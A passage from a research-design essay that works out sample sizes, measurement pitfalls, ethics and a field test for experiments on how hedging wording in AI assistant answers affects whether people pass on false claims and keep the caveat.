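That fall is only a guess, but it can be checked against Jaidka and colleagues' three-country study, where willingness to share false claims fell by about 0.12 standard deviations. For an outcome on a rating scale, the formula becomes n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d², where d is the effect in standard deviations. With d = 0.12, each group needs about 1,090 people. Jaidka and colleagues assigned between 1,037 and 1,100 people to each of their four groups, so the figure of about 2,200 participants in their summary seems to count only the two groups in one comparison.

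A choice between repeating a claim and leaving it out carries less information than a rating from 1 to 5. If 20% of people would repeat a claim, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations lowers the share to about 16.8%, and detecting that drop takes about 2,300 people per group.

Other studies suggest smaller effects and lower starting rates. Pennycook and Rand (2022) pooled 20 experiments with 26,863 participants in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* and found that drawing attention to accuracy reduced intentions to share false headlines by 10%. In *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025), participants would have shared an average of 6.8% of posts about conflict between men and women and 14.9% of posts about conflict between generations. The table shows how much these differences matter.

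| Assumed effect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Rating scale, d = 0.20 | 390 |
| Rating scale, d = 0.12 | 1,090 |
| Repetition falls from 20% to 16% | 1,440 |
| Repetition falls from 14.9% to 11.9% | 2,050 |
| Repetition falls from 20% to 16.8% (d = 0.12) | 2,300 |
| Repetition falls from 6.8% to 5.4% | 4,870 |
| Repetition falls from 20% to 18% | 6,040 |

An effect of 0.20 is possible. In *The Misleading count*, displaying how many users had called a post misleading reduced people's likelihood of sharing misinformation by 0.20. But raising the count from 20% to 80% of the number of likes made a difference of only 0.08 to 0.10. Differences between two hedges may be equally small, so the experiment is more likely to show that a hedge works than which of two similar hedges works better.

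These figures assume a single comparison and one decision per person. With eight treatments to compare with the plain claim, the researchers should lower the threshold for each comparison from 5% to 0.625%, which raises the requirement from 1,440 decisions to about 2,350. Each participant makes two decisions about hedged false claims, which reduces the number of people needed, but not by half, because someone who likes to tell stories will tend to repeat both claims. If the correlation between the two decisions is 0.2, the study needs about 2,820 decisions, or 1,410 people.

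Some participants will drop out or answer carelessly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* excluded about 11% of its participants for failing attention checks or answering too fast. If a fifth of those asked to return after two days don't, each group has to start with about 1,770 people, or about 16,000 for all nine groups.

That is a large experiment, so it could start with four groups (the plain claim, the first-person hedge, the specific reason and the request). These would need about 5,800 people in all, not far above the 5,151 that Warren and colleagues recruited. The other treatments could follow once the first results show whether r or k varies more.

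Caveat survival can be measured only in claims that participants repeat, so there are far fewer observations. If participants repeat 16% of the 2,820 hedged false claims in each treatment, that leaves about 450 repetitions per treatment. This is enough to detect a difference in caveat survival of about nine percentage points between two wordings, before correcting for multiple comparisons.

The third stage is smaller. In the tram example, keeping the hedge in one retelling out of three lowers average belief among hearers from 50% to about 43%. Detecting this drop takes about 880 ratings per treatment, or 1,430 with the stricter threshold. If each reader rates five messages, about 2,300 readers are enough for the eight treatments that include the claim. Researchers learn less from several ratings of one message than from ratings of different messages, so each message should have only one or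 two readers.

### Ways to get a misleading result

More participants can't make up for too few claims. Warren and colleagues used three questions, and Jaidka and colleagues used six items. Suppose a hedge reduces repetition by four points on average, but the reduction varies between claims with a standard deviation of four points. With six claims, that variation alone gives the average a margin of error of about ±3.2 points, however many people take part. With 60 claims, the margin is about ±1 point. A sensible minimum would therefore be 60 questions, each with a true and a false answer, and each participant would see only eight.

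Asking people whether they would repeat a claim is a poor substitute for examining the messages they send. In *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys*, Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020) found that headlines more people said they would share tended to get more shares on Twitter, with a correlation of 0.44. They caution that an intervention could change what people say in a survey without changing what they do on a platform.

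The link between stated and actual sharing may be weaker for individuals. Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025), in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, asked people whether they would donate their social media data to researchers, then invited the same people to do so nine months later. People's answers and their responses to the invitation had a correlation of 0.28. Donating data differs greatly from repeating a story, but the result is a reason to collect real messages.

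Ratings of intention can also be too low for a hedge to reduce them much. In *I don't trust them* (2024), participants said they were "extremely unlikely" to share a headline in 73% of cases, and somewhat or extremely likely in only 6%. A pilot should therefore check that participants in the plain treatment repeat roughly 20% of the false claims. If they repeat far fewer, the researchers need more engaging questions or a larger sample.

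Asking people to rate an answer's accuracy before they write the message would distort the results. As Ziv Epstein told MIT News, "The second you ask people about accuracy, you're prompting them." If accuracy prompts cut the sharing of false headlines by 10%, rating each answer first could lower repetition in the plain treatment from 20% to 18%, which is half the difference the experiment is meant to detect. Asking afterward could also distort the ratings, because Epstein, Sirlin and colleagues (2023), in *The Social Media Context Interferes with Truth Discernment*, found that considering whether to share news made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

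The simplest solution is to ask most participants only for a message, and to ask a separate random group only what they believe.

The wording of the invitation to write can influence what people send. In *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions*, people's answers about sharing distinguished true from false claims better when they were asked to respond "to the best of their knowledge". The invitation should avoid such phrases and be the same in every group.

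Some standard exclusion rules would also remove the behaviour being studied. *Investment task design*, the analysis plan for the experiment with the three bets, drops the shortest 5% of recordings because they are probably empty. In a repetition test, an empty message means the participant chose to repeat nothing, so dropping it would inflate r. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* excluded a participant who had consulted outside sources. A hedge can work by prompting people to look a claim up, so researchers should record the lookup and keep the participant.

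Any version of this test would be limited by having participants write to a stranger, because they have no reputation to lose with a stranger and little wish to amuse one. Recruiting pairs of friends would be more realistic, but it would be harder to organise and would spread false claims between people who trust each other.

### Ethics and debriefing

Researchers who show people false claims have to correct those claims afterwards. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) used a consent form stating that information in the study might not be accurate, and gave a corrective debriefing to everyone whose chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory.

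That consent statement is itself a general warning. If everyone reads that the information may be wrong, the plain treatment no longer shows how people respond to an answer without a warning. The researchers could mention inaccurate information among several other features of the study, well before the chat begins, but the statement would probably still shrink the measured effect of the general warning, and perhaps of the hedges too.

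The two-day delay raises a second difficulty, because an early correction would ruin the later message. Jaidka and colleagues faced the same problem and held back the full written debriefing until after the follow-up a week later, when everyone, including the control group, learned which captions were false. However, another sentence in their paper describes a debriefing at the end of each wave. Participants who don't return for the second stage would miss a debriefing at the end, so the researchers should send it to them directly. The people who read the messages also need a debriefing.

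The claims should be harmless if someone believes them for two days, such as a claim that there is a plague pit under a tram line. This rules out claims like a wrong drug dose, so the results may not apply to medical answers, where users might take a hedge more seriously.

### A field test with copy and share events

A company that runs an assistant could test some of the same wordings on real answers. It would select answers that there is reason to doubt, randomly assign each a wording, and record whether the user copies the text or creates a link to share the conversation. If the user copies part of the answer, the software can check whether the selection includes the hedge, which gives k for copied text.

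The company should only vary the wording of answers the model has already produced, without adding false claims. It also shouldn't remove hedges that users would otherwise have seen, particularly from answers about health or money. The fairest baseline is the current wording, with new wordings tested on answers that the assistant now states without a hedge.

Copying is probably rare, but companies have many answers to study. If users copy 2% of the answers in question, detecting a fall to 1.6% takes about 17,300 answers per wording. Finding out which answers were false is harder. Human checkers could grade a random sample, or companies could restrict the test to common questions whose answers they have already verified.

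A copy event doesn't show that anyone else received the claim, because the user may have pasted it into private notes or another chatbot. The company could get a rough idea of m by counting how often people open a shared link, but it would have no record of spoken conversations like the one at the woman's dinner. It also wouldn't learn what people retype from memory or whether a friend believed the claim. A fall in copying could also mean that users typed the claim out themselves without the hedge.

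Copied text can reveal illnesses, legal problems or the names of other people. The software should therefore check it on the user's own device and send back only which wording the answer had, whether the user copied it, and whether the selection included the hedge. The company should publish totals, delete the individual records after a fixed period, and let users opt out. It shouldn't try to identify the people who open a link, because they never agreed to take part.

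These limits would prevent the company from following a claim from one person to the next. Mosleh and colleagues faced a similar barrier in their Twitter study and compared headlines rather than individual people, partly for privacy reasons. The laboratory experiment would have to provide b1, b0 and the value of k for speech, and the field test would show whether hedges change r outside the laboratory.

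### Results that would favour each wording

The main criterion is how many false beliefs hearers hold, weighed against how many true beliefs are lost. The table shows the pattern of results that would favour each treatment.

| Treatment | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Plain claim | Hedges reduce the spread of true claims at least as much as false ones, or make unhedged false claims spread further |
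| General warning | Repetition of false claims falls and repetition of true ones doesn't |
| First-person hedge | Repetition falls for unhedged false claims as well as hedged ones, with little loss of true claims |
| Impersonal hedge | Repetition falls as much as with "I'm not certain", but unhedged true claims spread as usual |
| Percentage | Senders include the number, and readers believe the claim less when they see it |
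| Specific reason for doubt | Senders repeat the reason more often than other hedges, and it lowers readers' belief more |
| Hedge inside the claim | "May" survives so much more often, especially in pasted text, that it makes up for its weaker effect on belief |
| Request to pass on the doubt | Caveat survival rises by more than enough to offset any extra repetition |
| Omission | Few participants find the false claim elsewhere, and the true claims lost matter less than the false beliefs prevented |

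With the numbers in the earlier example, if 80% of repetitions keep the doubt and 30% of people who hear the doubt still believe the claim, the request does better than the first-person hedge when fewer than about 20% of users repeat the claim. It does worse than the plain claim when more than about 29% repeat it.

The best wording may also depend on when and how people repeat the claim. If the specific reason does best in messages recorded two days later and "may have" does best in pasted text, an assistant could use both in one sentence. The nine treatments don't include that combination, so it would need a further test.
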